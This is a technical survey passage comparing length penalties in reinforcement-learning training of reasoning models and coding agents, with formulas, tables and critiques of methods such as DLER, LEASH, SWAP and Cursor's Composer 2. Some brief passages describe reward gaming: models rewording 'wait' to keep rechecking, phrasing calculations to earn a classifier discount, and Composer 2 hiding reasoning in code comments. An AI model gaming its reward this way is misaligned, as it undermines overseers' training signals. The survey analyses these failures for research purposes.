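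In experiments by Chen and colleagues, separate normalisation gave higher accuracy than a combined reward as responses got shorter, at every penalty setting they compared. Their full method did so badly with a combined reward that they left that result off the chart.

Normalising each reward separately also distinguishes groups that GRPO treats alike. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within a length limit. GRPO gives the better rollout the same advantage whether it scores higher on one reward or both, whereas GDPO gives it twice the advantage if it scores higher on both.

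GDPO does not solve every case in which rollouts have the same total reward. If two rollouts are right but too long and a third is wrong but short, each has a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives all three zero advantage and they provide no training signal. GDPO with equal weights also gives them zero advantage, because the standardised values for correctness and length are exact opposites and add up to zero. This contradicts the GDPO paper, which says that its method would give non-zero advantages here. The designer still has to give correctness more weight than length.

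A test of GDPO on mathematics used a length reward of 1 for any response of up to 4,000 tokens, right or wrong. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

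GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models, but none of the models fully regained its original accuracy on this benchmark. On the easier MATH problems, the two methods differed by less than a point for the two larger models. With either method, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward dropped. Correctness then recovered more fully under GDPO than under GRPO.

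### Right answers compared with wrong ones

Another distortion remains when a method leaves out the division. Peng and colleagues call it the dilution of the length baseline. If the penalty is correct-only and a share p of the rollouts is right, a right answer's advantage before any division is:

(1 − p) − c × (length − p × average length of right answers)

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right, the right ones average 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. The formula compares each right answer's length with 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. A right answer of average length therefore has an advantage of 0.45, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. A right answer longer than 8,500 tokens has a negative advantage, so training discourages it. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a length penalty lowers a long right answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17.

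The diluted baseline weakens the preference for right answers over wrong ones. It does not strengthen the preference for short right answers over long ones, because it lowers the advantage of every right answer by the same amount. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation largely restores the preference for right answers over wrong ones, and does so completely if the right answers are equally long.

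Peng and colleagues also describe how a fixed penalty coefficient can cut reasoning that hard problems need and still leave padding on easy ones. Their remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), computes separate advantages for correctness and length. It compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the length advantage by the share of rollouts that were correct. The pressure to be brief is therefore strongest on problems the model always solves and close to zero on those it rarely solves.

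They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in several ways. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0% (4,662) | 21.9% (12,158) |
| No length term | 86.1% (4,166) | 25.0% (11,202) |
| GRPO with a linear penalty | 84.3% (3,069) | 23.3% (10,160) |
| DDCA | 86.2% (3,248) | 26.5% (9,616) |
| DDCA without difficulty scaling | 86.3% (3,044) | 21.9% (8,992) |
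| DDCA comparing lengths across all rollouts | 86.5% (3,973) | 25.4% (11,111) |

The linear penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. DDCA scored 85.0% there with 1,211 tokens, about the same accuracy as training with no length term. A second model, already trained with reinforcement learning, lost ten points on GSM8K under the linear penalty, and its answers shrank to 224 tokens. The cancellation in groups where every answer is correct should produce this pattern, because those groups are most common on easy problems.

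Of DDCA's two parts, the difficulty scaling made more difference to accuracy. Removing it lowered the AIME 2025 score by 4.6 points, although that is only between one and two of the exam's 30 questions. Comparing lengths only among correct answers mainly saved tokens. Removing that part barely changed accuracy, so the diluted baseline does not seem to have hurt accuracy much in these runs.

### DLER: truncation with a different training method

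*DLER* ("Doing Length pEnalty Right") keeps truncation as its penalty, scoring any response over 4,000 tokens as 0, and changes other parts of the training. Liu and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models this way on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Under ordinary GRPO, the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as its answers got shorter.

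The first change was to divide each reward's difference from the group mean by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's. If 15 rollouts score 1 and one scores 0 for running over the limit, GRPO gives that one an advantage of −3.87. The batch's standard deviation is usually larger than that group's, so dividing by it makes such extreme advantages smaller. With this change, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around three points above GRPO's at a similar response length.

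The paper's theoretical explanation for this gain is weak. It argues that truncation makes rewards more variable and that greater variability biases the advantages. But the proof assumes that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies rewards more when they are more spread out, when in fact it magnifies them less. The measured gain does not depend on the proof.

Next, they raised a limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. The limit affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. With the higher limit, the model kept exploring a wider range of continuations.

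The last change removed prompts that taught the model nothing. Early in training, all 16 rollouts scored 0 on nearly half of the prompts, mainly because every response ran over the limit. Later, all 16 scored 1 on about 40% of prompts. The researchers discarded both kinds and drew new prompts until the batch was full. Average length settled at about 2,000 tokens without this step, but with it, length first fell and then rose as the model learned to use more of its 4,000-token budget on harder problems.

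The table compares the results with those of a LASER variant whose target adjusts to difficulty. The last column averages length over five benchmarks.

| Model | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 84.3% | 5,500 | 29.8% | 16,916 | 10,499 |
| 1.5B, LASER variant | 85.3% | 2,685 | 30.6% | 8,194 | 4,882 |
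| 1.5B, DLER | 87.0% | 1,652 | 34.4% | 3,551 | 2,466 |
| 7B, original | 93.6% | 3,999 | 55.4% | 13,241 | 7,747 |
| 7B, LASER variant | 93.5% | 1,759 | 55.2% | 5,691 | 3,209 |
| 7B, DLER | 94.2% | 1,634 | 55.6% | 3,230 | 2,405 |

Tests by Chang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, support these results. With responses capped at 8,192 tokens, the released DLER models had the highest accuracy on all five of the group's benchmarks at both model sizes, ahead of the group's own method.

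### How much of the damage came from the training method

Liu and colleagues conclude that poor optimisation, not the simplicity of the penalty, caused the accuracy losses in earlier work. The evidence for this is good in the case of truncation. In the earlier LASER experiments, a limit of 8,192 tokens lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME score by about four points. DLER used the same training problems with half that limit and raised the score by nearly five points.

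They also tried other penalties with the same training recipe, including LASER and the maximum version of L1. Each gave a different compromise between accuracy and length, and none was clearly better than truncation on both. LASER did better with this recipe than in its published form.

These tests don't establish the broader claim that the design of the penalty hardly matters. Truncation, L1's maximum version and LASER all avoid rewarding a wrong answer for being short, so the comparison doesn't show that better optimisation would fix a penalty that does.

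The later GDPO experiments suggest that separate normalisation does not fully prevent a length reward from lowering accuracy, even with DLER's higher limit on updates and its filtering of prompts. When right and wrong answers both earned the length reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME fell from 55.4% to 53.1%. Cutting the reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how many responses exceeded the length limit. When only right answers earned the reward, accuracy rose to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Even so, changing the reward alone affected AIME accuracy more than switching from GRPO to GDPO had.

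The effect of a length penalty is also hard to separate from that of the training method. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, and for a continuous length term this determines whether a coefficient of 0.01 breaks ties or dominates on easy prompts. Two penalty formulas compared under GRPO may differ mainly in how this division rescales them.

DLER lost some accuracy on Nemotron-8B, a stronger model. It cut average length from 5,996 tokens to 2,735, but the AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, or about one question. Liu and colleagues suspect that public training problems are too easy for such a model. They recovered the loss without more training by taking the largest quarter of the weight changes from training, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME and averaged 3,237 tokens over the five benchmarks.

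## Penalties that adjust to difficulty, training stage or individual steps

A fixed coefficient applies the same penalty per token on every problem and at every stage of training. A test by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *LACONIC* shows how hard that coefficient is to choose. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, with a penalty on tokens beyond a budget of 1,000, and changed only the coefficient.

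| Coefficient | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.3% | 1,767 | 29.6% | 6,122 |
| 0.001 | 82.7% | 2,089 | 27.9% | 5,834 |
| 0.01 | 81.7% | 1,927 | 26.3% | 4,709 |
| 0.05 | 78.3% | 1,018 | 21.7% | 2,417 |

The two smaller coefficients did not shorten answers on MATH, the easier benchmark. A coefficient of 0.05 made the answers short, but the model lost more than a quarter of its correct answers on AIME.

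Adaptive methods set the length penalty based on something the developer measures during training, such as how often the model solves a problem or how much a reasoning step helps. These measurements are also proxies, and each can be wrong in a different way.

### Difficulty: the Adaptive Length Penalty

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, estimate difficulty from the rollouts that GRPO samples anyway. If the model solves a problem in 14 of 16 attempts, they treat it as easy for that model, and if it succeeds only twice, as hard. Their Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) multiplies the coefficient by the share of attempts that succeed:

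reward = correctness − β × length × max(share of rollouts that are right, 1/K)

K is the number of rollouts, 16 in their runs. The floor of 1/K keeps a small penalty on problems that the model never solves. The paper defines one symbol in its formula both as the answer's length and as a constant. The version here uses length, since otherwise the penalty would be the same for long and short answers. With β at 0.0000001, the value in the main experiments, an answer of 4,000 tokens loses:

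| Right answers out of 16 | Multiplier | Penalty for 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.000025 |

GRPO largely undoes this scaling when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 rollouts are right or all 16 are wrong, the multiplier cancels, as a fixed coefficient would. A group of 16 failures is then pushed towards shorter answers as strongly as a group of 16 successes, although the formula sets the penalty for the failures 16 times lower. In a group that is half right, a difference of 3,000 tokens changes the advantage by only about 0.0003, while the difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is 2.

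So if the training used GRPO's usual division, nearly all the pressure came from groups in which every attempt had the same outcome. The method could still adapt to difficulty, because all-correct groups are most common on easy problems, but the success rate in the formula would contribute little to that adaptation. A result from Xiang and colleagues is consistent with this. When they cut β to a tenth in a run on another small model, answers grew by 57% on MATH-500 and only 9% on AIME, and accuracy fell slightly instead of rising.

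After 100 steps of training with ALP, DeepScaleR-1.5B's average answer on MATH-500 fell from 2,326 tokens to 646, and accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, length fell from 3,906 to 2,254 tokens and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. But the evaluation cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, and an average of 3,906 means that the original model usually reached that limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues measured the original model at 38.8% on AIME 2024. ALP clearly helps a model work within a tight limit, but these results don't measure how it affects accuracy on problems that need longer answers.

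The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times for the original model. Xiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to judge difficulty. However, the cut-off lowers the original model's ratio by limiting its longest answers. A model trained with Arora and Zanette's formula reached a ratio of 4.57, even though that formula has no term for difficulty.

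A low success rate also doesn't always justify allowing long answers. The answer key may be wrong, the question may depend on a fact the model doesn't know, or the model may make the same early mistake every time. The formula then penalizes length only lightly, even though more tokens achieve nothing. If the model can often guess the right answer, its success rate is high, so the formula gives the heaviest penalty to the careful working that might replace the guess.

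### Average length: LEASH and LACONIC

Two methods from 2026 adjust one coefficient for the whole run, much as a thermostat adjusts heating. The designer sets a target for average length. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, then change the coefficient after each batch:

new coefficient = old coefficient + step size × (average length / target − 1)

The coefficient rises when answers are too long on average and falls when they are short enough, within limits of 0 and 1. A right answer starts from a reward of +1 and a wrong one from −1, and answers over the target lose:

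penalty = coefficient × (length / target − 1)

The table shows three updates with the settings that Li and colleagues used for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model: a target of 8,000 tokens, a starting coefficient of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. The average lengths are made up.

| Batch | Average length | Change in coefficient | New coefficient | Reward for a right answer of 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
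| 1 | 16,000 | +0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 12,000 | +0.025 | 0.275 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 6,000 | −0.0125 | 0.2625 | 0.7375 |

An answer already under the target gains nothing by being shorter. LACONIC has almost the same update, and Liu and colleagues tested removing this exemption. When they let the penalty become a bonus for answers under the budget, a small Qwen mathematics model's training accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and its answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens. The model later recovered, possibly because the update lowers the coefficient when answers are too short, which a fixed penalty would not do.

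LEASH also keeps every reward between −1 and +1, to avoid extreme updates. This turns it into a correct-only penalty, because a wrong answer already has the lowest possible reward and cannot lose more for its length. The same limit can erase the difference between right and wrong. With a target of 4,000 tokens and a coefficient of 0.5, a right answer of 20,000 tokens scores −1, like any failure. LACONIC guards against this with a ceiling on the coefficient:

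ceiling = budget / (maximum length − budget)

At the ceiling, a right answer of the maximum length scores 0, and every shorter right answer scores more than that.

Li and colleagues compared the adjusted coefficient with one fixed at its starting value. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with token counts in brackets.

| Model and target | Original | Fixed coefficient | Adjusted coefficient |
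|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% (15,727) | 31.5% (6,635) | 33.9% (5,873) |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 73.5% (15,953) | 74.6% (14,428) |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 69.9% (12,072) | 70.1% (12,042) |

The adjustment brought a modest gain in the first two rows. In the third, both versions lost more than five points and ended up nearly identical, so the damage came from the target, which the designer still has to choose. LACONIC gives better evidence because it tested three fixed values, while each of these comparisons used only one. When its coefficient adjusted to the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the model averaged 47.1% over four benchmarks with 1,643 tokens, compared with 41.5% and 1,528 tokens when the coefficient was fixed at 0.05.

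Both methods penalize each answer that exceeds the target, and those are mostly answers to hard problems. This leaves less room for long answers to hard problems than a target for the average suggests. When Liu and colleagues halved LACONIC's budget from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on AIME and by 1.9 on MATH. They also prove a bound on how much reward the model can lose, relative to the best model that meets the budget, because short answers are exempt from the penalty. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the bound guarantees very little because it allows a loss of 50 percentage points.

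Because the coefficient depends on average length, it falls in the same way whether a model cuts repetition or gives up sooner. A run of hard problems raises it even when the model's habits have not changed, although small step sizes smooth this out. GRPO's division also limits the feedback, since changes to the coefficient have an effect mainly in mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers. Li and colleagues removed the problems that their 4-billion-parameter model always solved or always failed in four attempts, which should have left more mixed groups than usual.

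### Training stage: the lazy length penalty

A length penalty can also do harm by coming too early, as it did when Yuan and colleagues applied the Kimi k1.5 formula from the start of training. Yuan and colleagues call their remedy the lazy length penalty. It applies only to right answers, and only to those more than a set distance longer than the shortest right one. A third condition concerns the state of training. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, an earlier version of the same paper, state it as:

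use the length term only if batch accuracy ≥ best batch accuracy so far − 0.05

If the best batch so far reached 70%, a batch at 66% includes the length term and a batch at 64% does not.

The abstract of the published version describes a penalty that begins only once accuracy is improving steadily. In the earlier version, the length term is active from the start, because the first batch is automatically the best so far, and it switches off only when accuracy drops. The researchers' own plots show it acting throughout training. Restricting the penalty to right answers probably delays its effect more than the accuracy rule does, since a model that rarely succeeds is rarely penalized.

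With all three conditions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on logic puzzles reached 93% accuracy, and its responses averaged 535 tokens at the end of training. The same training without a length term gave 79% accuracy and an average of 2,632 tokens. A 14-point gain from a length term is unusual, and part of it may come from the 4,096-token response limit, which longer reasoning would hit more often. In three mathematics set-ups, accuracy stayed within two points of training without a length term, and final responses were 20% to 45% shorter. When Yuan and colleagues applied the length term regardless of accuracy, responses got shorter but accuracy fell.

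Batch accuracy is noisy. Each batch in the logic experiment held eight puzzles with eight attempts each, so chance alone can move its accuracy by more than five percentage points. One easy batch can set an accuracy record that switches the penalty off for many later batches, even though the model has not got worse.

### Alternating phases: Toggle

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports a different problem with training in stages, "length-overfitting", in which a model trained under a rigid budget keeps cutting its reasoning short even when a user later allows it many more tokens. The model can then no longer use extra computation on hard problems.

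Toggle, the team's remedy, switches between two rewards every m training iterations. In the unlimited phase, a correct answer receives its normal reward at any length up to the maximum. In the limited phase, a correct answer that exceeds the problem's budget receives no reward only if the model's average accuracy on that problem has reached a threshold. The team sets each problem's budget once, at the start, as a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers to that problem.

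Suppose the threshold is 60% and a problem's budget is 5,000 tokens. A right answer takes 7,000.

| Phase | Model's accuracy on the problem | Reward for the 7,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 75% | 0 |
| Limited | 40% | 1 |
| Unlimited | Any | 1 |

On Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, Toggle reduced output by 25% to 30% on average with little effect on scores. The team also saw less repeated checking and mechanical calculation. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened answers on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test science and general knowledge.

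These results show that Toggle saves tokens on a very large model, whereas most other evidence on adaptive penalties comes from models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They don't show that Toggle prevents length-overfitting, because the report doesn't compare a model trained with Toggle to one trained with a constant budget when both are allowed to reason for longer after training.

The accuracy threshold protects quality only up to the threshold itself. In the example, the limit would stay in force while accuracy on the problem fell from 95% to 60%. The team does not publish its threshold, so the size of the possible drop is unknown. The budgets can also be wrong, because they are based on the model's answers before this training. If the only early success on a problem was a lucky short guess, the budget will be too small for real working and will stay that way for the rest of training. The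 unlimited phases reduce the effect of this error because they reward full working again.

### Individual steps: SWAP

All the penalties so far judge a response as a whole. If a correct solution contains one useful page and one useless page, both lose the same amount. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try to charge the useless page more. Their method, SWAP, has four stages:

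1. It splits the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens, up to 25 of them.
2. After each step, it measures how much probability the model would give to the correct answer if it had to answer at that point. The step's gain is the rise in the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the answer's tokens.
3. It sets a total penalty for any response longer than the median right answer in the group, equal to the excess length as a fraction of the median.
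4. It divides that total among the steps, with each step's share proportional to e^(−gain/τ), where τ controls how unequal the shares are.

Suppose the median right answer has 2,000 tokens and a response has 3,000, so the total penalty is 0.5. With τ at 1 and only three steps, the penalty might divide like this:

| Step | Gain | Share of penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 1.5 | 12% | 0.06 |
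| Checks the equation again | 0 | 55% | 0.27 |
| Solves it | 0.5 | 33% | 0.17 |

SWAP also gives each step a progress reward equal to how far the step raises the answer's probability above its previous highest level. These step rewards and penalties affect training only when the final answer is right.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 53.4%, and average length fell from 9,775 tokens to 3,486. Variants of the method show which parts did the work:

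| Variant | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Progress reward, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Penalty divided equally among steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Penalty divided by gain (SWAP) | 53.4% | 3,486 |
| Length penalty on the whole response, no step rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy occurred without any length penalty. Dividing the penalty among steps according to their gain then used 25% fewer tokens than dividing it equally, at the same accuracy. This is good evidence that the gains can be used to find text the model doesn't need. Li and colleagues gave the step rewards a weight of 0.3, and accuracy on AIME dropped sharply when the weight was above about 0.4.

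SWAP is less selective than it appears from its formula. Each token's advantage adds up the step rewards from its own step to the end of the response, so a useless step just before a breakthrough is also credited for it.

The gain depends on the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer. A check that finds no mistake has a gain of about zero, even though the same habit would catch an error on another problem. If the model guesses the right number and then writes a step questioning it, that step lowers the probability and takes the largest share of the penalty. If the model has memorised a problem, the probability is high before it writes anything, so none of its reasoning appears to help.

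### The function of a step: phase-conditioned shaping

*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) adjusts an existing penalty according to the kind of work each passage does. A small text classifier gives each passage one or more of three labels: reasoning (forming constraints), execution (carrying out calculations) and revision (changing approach). The penalty comes from a method called DECS and already singles out particular tokens in right answers.

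A passage labelled only as reasoning receives 90% of the usual penalty, and one labelled as both reasoning and execution receives 95%. Passages labelled only as execution or only as revision receive the full penalty. A passage that exactly repeats an earlier sentence of at least eight words or symbols receives 110%. The treatment of the final answer doesn't change.

The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tested it on 1,379 questions in mathematics and science. Compared with DECS alone, average length fell by 3.1%, from 7,188 tokens to 6,963, and accuracy stayed at 62.1%. The share of questions with at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. The paper reports five pairs of training runs, more than most work in this area. The extra penalty for repetition had almost no effect by itself, so the labels are the likely cause of the improvement.

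That is a little surprising, because the labels only reduce the penalty. The most likely explanation is that GRPO-style normalisation compares rewards across the group, so reducing the penalty on reasoning makes the penalty on other passages relatively larger. The effect is small, as expected from adjustments of at most 10%.

The classifier was trained on only 300 passages of mathematics. On new passages, it scored 0.72 out of 1 on macro-F1, a standard measure of agreement, against labels that language models proposed and one of the researchers inspected. It relies on word patterns, so a model could in principle get the discount by phrasing a calculation as if it were setting up a constraint. The discount is so small that the model would gain little by doing this, and a wrong label does little harm. Both risks would grow if Chen and colleagues widened the range of weights to save more tokens.

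### Penalties on words such as "wait"

The crudest way to find wasted steps is to look for words that often introduce them. The training method ARLCP and the developers of the language model Mellum2 penalise such words, including "wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking something. Counting these words needs no classifier or extra computation, but it measures wording rather than whether a step is useful. A model can replace "wait" with "let me make sure" and keep rechecking, or it can drop a check that would have found a mistake.

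Word counts per answer can fall simply because answers get shorter. During LEASH training, Li and colleagues counted expressions of rethinking, including "wait" and "double-check", in answers to AIME problems. The count fell from 9.4 per answer to 3.7, and they concluded that the model had cut excessive self-checking. But the answers had also shrunk from about 16,900 tokens to 6,200, and the count per thousand tokens rose slightly, from 0.56 to 0.60.

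The counts for ALP look different. The trained model's answers were 49% as long as the original's, and its expressions of exploration, planning and repetition fell by a similar proportion, to between 45% and 52% of their earlier level. Words for verification fell to 34%, and signs of backtracking such as "wait" fell to 38%. By these figures, the model cut planning slightly more than repetition, and checking most of all, although Xiang and colleagues describe the result as selective compression that preserves planning. The word counts don't show whether the lost checks were useful, because they don't measure how often checks caught an error.

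In the DLER experiments, the model kept exploring more widely once the developers let it raise the probability of words such as "Wait" more freely. A penalty on those words would discourage exploration on every problem, including the hard ones, where the model is most likely to need a second approach.

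## Penalties for agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that uses software tools. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, receives the results as more text, and continues until it finishes the task. Each round of writing and receiving results is called a turn. Most of the penalties described so far count the tokens a model writes, but much of the time and computation an agent uses goes to other things.

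A 20-token command can return a log of 10,000 tokens. The log stays in the model's context, so the model processes it again on every later turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reprocesses a total of 380,000 tokens of earlier material over 20 turns. Making two calls per turn would gather the same material in 10 turns and reduce that total to 180,000. Providers store text they have already processed, which makes reprocessing it cheaper but not free.

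Tools also take time to run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that when Reflection trained the open model Beam on coding and other agent tasks, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour. In about one in five training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. An agent may write very few tokens while it waits for a slow test suite.

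### Counting tool calls

A designer could instead penalise the number of tool calls. *CARE-PO* (2026) argues against using the raw count, because tasks differ widely in how many calls they need. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) handles this with an allowance based on a reference solution. If the reference makes four calls, the model can make six before the penalty starts.

In that experiment, removing the penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about nine points. Another part of the reward gave credit for making the calls in the reference solution, so without the penalty a model could earn more by making extra calls, some of which might match. The method needs a reference solution for every task, though, and it treats a call that returns one line the same as a call that returns a whole file.

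A penalty on calls can also stop a model from learning to use tools. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may make the model less likely to try them. An early length penalty similarly hurt accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiments. *CARE-PO* multiplies the value of a completed task by an efficiency factor, so a failed attempt scores below every successful one, even if it makes fewer calls.

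### Composer 2: a curve that flattens

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the coding tool Cursor, describes a coding agent trained from Kimi K2.5. The input to the penalty, x, is a weighted sum of six quantities: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens in tool output, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns.

The table shows why the weights matter, using made-up values of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens written, 0.02 per 1,000 tokens of tool output, 0.02 per call and 0.05 per turn. All three agents write 3,000 tokens, so a penalty on output tokens alone would be the same for each.

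| Agent | Tool calls | Turns | Tool output | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the relevant files | 6 | 3 | 10,000 | 0.77 |
| Reads widely, one call per turn | 30 | 30 | 50,000 | 3.40 |
| Reads widely, three calls per turn | 30 | 10 | 50,000 | 2.40 |

Cursor then converts x into a penalty:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, the formula simplifies to:

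C(x) = x / (1 + x)

The first unit of effort adds 0.50 to the penalty, the second adds 0.17 and the third adds 0.08. The total penalty stays below 1 however much effort the agent uses. If this were the only term besides a correctness reward of 1, every successful rollout would score above zero and no failed one would.

The penalty has an upper limit only when q is above 1. The exponent 1 − q is then negative, so (1 + kx)^(1 − q) shrinks towards zero as x grows, and the penalty approaches 1 / (k(q − 1)). When q is below 1, the exponent is positive and the penalty grows without limit. The formula divides by zero when q is exactly 1, but as q approaches 1 the penalty approaches ln(1 + kx) / k, which also has no upper limit. The table shows the penalty for four values of q, with k = 1.

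| x | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.32 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 99 | 18.00 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

Cursor chose a flattening curve because users notice extra effort more on a task that needs a few calls than on one that needs hundreds. Suppose an extra round of testing adds one unit of effort. With q at 2, that round adds 0.17 to the penalty if the agent has already used one unit and 0.009 if it has used nine. Under the condition given earlier for extra length, the testing must raise the chance of success by 17 percentage points in the first case and by about one in the second. The penalty therefore grows more slowly on long tasks, without any estimate of difficulty.

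The weakness is that x does not distinguish a model that has wandered from one working on a hard task. With q at 2, an agent that has already spent nine units can spend another 90 for an extra penalty of only 0.09, so it has little reason to stop. The curve also favours uneven effort. Two attempts of nine units each have an average penalty of 0.90, but the average falls to 0.47 if one attempt uses almost no units and the other uses 18.

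None of the six quantities measures time, so a call that runs tests for ten minutes counts the same as one that lists a folder if both return equally long results. Cursor describes no exemption for failed rollouts, so a short failure would score above a long one. Like Dr. GRPO, Cursor omits the division by the group's standard deviation to avoid magnifying small differences in behaviour.

### What Cursor saw during training

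Cursor found that penalties of this kind led the model to work more efficiently, for example by making several tool calls in parallel. The formula would encourage this if turns carry much weight, as the last two rows of the first table show. Cursor reports this as an observation and gives no figure for how much the penalty contributed.

Cursor also noticed two unwanted behaviours. The model began to leave long chains of thought in code comments, and at times it used only the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor occasionally added rewards to correct such behaviour.

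The *Composer 2 Technical Report* does not attribute either behaviour to the length penalty, although the penalty could have encouraged both. If a token in a tool call carried half the weight of a thinking token, moving 400 tokens of reasoning into a comment would halve their contribution to x. One terminal command can also replace several calls by searching a folder, printing several files and editing one of them. But the model may also have used the terminal because it was the most flexible tool. Testing whether the penalty encouraged these behaviours would take a second training run with different token weights in the penalty.

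Other developers penalise or correct bad tool use directly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) combines a capped length penalty with separate penalties for the part of a rollout that contains a malformed tool call. For the next Composer model, Cursor inserted a short hint where the model had gone wrong, such as a list of the available tools after it called one that did not exist. Cursor then trained the model towards what the model would have written with the hint, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

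### FrogNano: a free allowance and half credit

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a much smaller coding agent, with 4 billion parameters. Their penalty applies only to rollouts that succeed and finish on their own. If such a rollout writes n tokens and the free allowance is N, then:

reward = 1 if n ≤ N, and 1 − α × ln(n/N) if n > N

FrogNano's penalty curve flattens like Cursor's. Beyond the allowance, it has the same logarithmic form as Cursor's at q = 1, and each doubling of length adds the same amount to the penalty. But FrogNano doesn't penalize the first steps, which Cursor penalizes most.

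A rollout that solves the task but runs out of tokens, turns or time gets a reward of 0.5, because the tests can still check the code it left behind. It would get no reward under plain truncation. The table uses an allowance of 10,000 tokens and two made-up values of α.

| Outcome | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in up to 10,000 tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Solved in 20,000 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Solved in 40,000 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
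| Solved in 80,000 | 0.79 | −0.04 |
| Solved but cut off | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Not solved | 0 | 0 |

With the smaller α, the order is sensible. With the larger one, a finished solution of 40,000 tokens scores below one the system cut off, and at 80,000 it scores below a failure. A logarithm grows slowly but has no maximum, so the designer still has to check the longest rollouts.

Kim and colleagues do divide by each group's standard deviation, but like Chang and colleagues, they discard groups in which every rollout had the same outcome.

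They added the penalty in the third of five rounds of training because the model's reasoning had been getting longer, which made each round more expensive. The penalty limited that growth, and they noticed no clear loss of performance. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the solve rate rose from 53.1% before the penalty to 61.5% at the end of training. Each round also added new training tasks, so the rise does not show how the penalty affected accuracy.

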